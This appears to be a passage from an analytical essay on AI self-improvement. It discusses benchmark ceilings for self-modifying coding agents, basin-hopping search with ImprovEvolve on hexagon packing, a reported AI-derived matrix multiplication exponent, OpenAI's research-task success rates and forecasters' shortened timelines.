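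A score of 93.2% leaves only about four tasks unsolved. Even a perfect successor could gain less than seven points, so scores have to level off whether or not the agent keeps improving. Harder tests leave much more room for improvement. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, the same code scored 26.7%, up from 16.7% for the starting code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's code gained 27 points on Polyglot but scored 13.3% on the SWE-bench Pro sample, below the starting code, so some of its improvements were evidently specific to Polyglot.

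Dyachenko's puzzles show the same problem on a smaller scale. Nine programs reproduced every example grid, but three of them gave the wrong answer on the final grid. Those three searches stopped at the wrong rule because their programs already had perfect scores on the examples, so a better program could not score higher.

### Leaving a peak on purpose

Archives let a search go back to a different starting point. A search can also leave a peak by disturbing the current design and climbing again. In the three-part NK example, changing any two parts of the lower peak, 111, gives a design from which the only way up is to the higher peak, 000. Changing one part isn't enough for a greedy walker, which climbs straight back to 111.

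Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, had a language model write functions for basin-hopping, a search method known to physicists and chemists. One function creates a starting solution, one improves a solution, and one disturbs it by a chosen amount. The search repeatedly disturbs its best solution, improves the result, and keeps it only if it is at least as good as the previous best. The disturbances start large and get smaller, then the cycle begins again.

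One test problem was to fit 11 identical hexagons, with sides of length 1, into the smallest possible larger hexagon. In the best packing found by people, the larger hexagon had sides of length 3.9434. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models evolve programs, reduced this to 3.9301, and commercial optimization software later reached 3.9249. ImprovEvolve reached 3.9245.

ImprovEvolve's best packing resembles AlphaEvolve's, so AlphaEvolve had probably stopped before finding the best arrangement in its own region. ImprovEvolve also found a packing with a quite different structure and a side length of 3.9269. Kravatskiy and colleagues take this as a sign that the landscape has several deep basins. A search that moved one hexagon slightly at a time would have trouble getting from one basin to another.

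People helped ImprovEvolve set some of its records. For 23 hexagons, the evolved program found a side length of 5.4848, and it reached 5.4000 only after an expert edited the code. ImprovEvolve also doesn't improve itself, because the better search programs its language model produces don't make the model better at writing the next one.

The same approach could work for a self-modifying agent, which might remove several features at once and rebuild from there. It would have to complete a whole new climb before it knew whether removing them had helped. A climb takes little compute for hexagons, but more for an agent that needs hundreds of programming tasks to measure each version.

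### A mathematical record that was not a limit

Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the school method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> operations. Over several decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.376 by 1990, but by 2024 it had fallen only to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the lower limit to be 2.

Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying matrices in October 2026, which outside researchers have since re-proved. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 and that no method can do better. The exponent is formalized in the proof checker Lean.

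The long plateau near 2.37 was therefore not the limit of what was possible, but it may have been something like a peak for the methods people were using. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved in 2015 that no refinement of the approach behind the records of the time could get below about 2.31. Reaching 2.25 required a different approach, which is a large step in design space.

The new exponent is a global optimum, so no AI system will lower it further, however intelligent it is. Future systems could still find methods that are simpler or faster for matrices of practical size.

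The discovery doesn't show compounding either. AI systems do a lot of matrix multiplication, so a faster method could in principle speed up the development of their successors. But the exponent describes only how the work grows for very large matrices, and leaves out constant factors that can make a method useless in practice. Lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 would cut the work for matrices with a million rows by a factor of about five if the constants were equal, but they may not be.

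### Evidence from whole laboratories

Self-modifying agents are small experiments, and most don't change the underlying model. AI companies also change their models, and AI does a growing share of the work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

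These figures are good evidence that AI is becoming more useful for AI research, but they don't measure how much faster the research becomes. If all the work consisted of such tasks, and AI instantly completed the ones it succeeded at while people took as long as before on the rest, research could be at most 1.3 times as fast with a 23% success rate and 1.9 times as fast with 46%. One more doubling, to 92%, would raise the limit to 12.5 times. A steadily rising success rate could therefore make research accelerate suddenly late in the process, provided that the hardest tasks don't delay the rest of the work.

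The figures can't show how much AI itself contributed to the improvement. People still assigned the tasks, and OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The improvement could come from better models, more computing power per task, or researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Compounding would mean that the March agents' work made the October agents better than they would otherwise have been, and that the October agents then contributed even more.

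Forecasters have nevertheless taken the recent evidence seriously. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, reported only slightly shorter timelines in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026), but its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) shortened them sharply. All of the November update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that update, the author who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

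Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. That supports A1 more than A2, the premise that gains in search ability outweigh the rising difficulty of the next improvement. If AI doubles a laboratory's speed and the gain stays at double, research moves faster but the loop does not keep accelerating. Evidence for A2 would be a speed-up that kept growing enough to offset harder problems while staff and computing power stayed constant. AI companies keep adding computing power, so they are unlikely to run that experiment deliberately. Researchers will probably have to estimate how much the added computing power contributes and subtract it, as Cunningham and colleagues tried to do.
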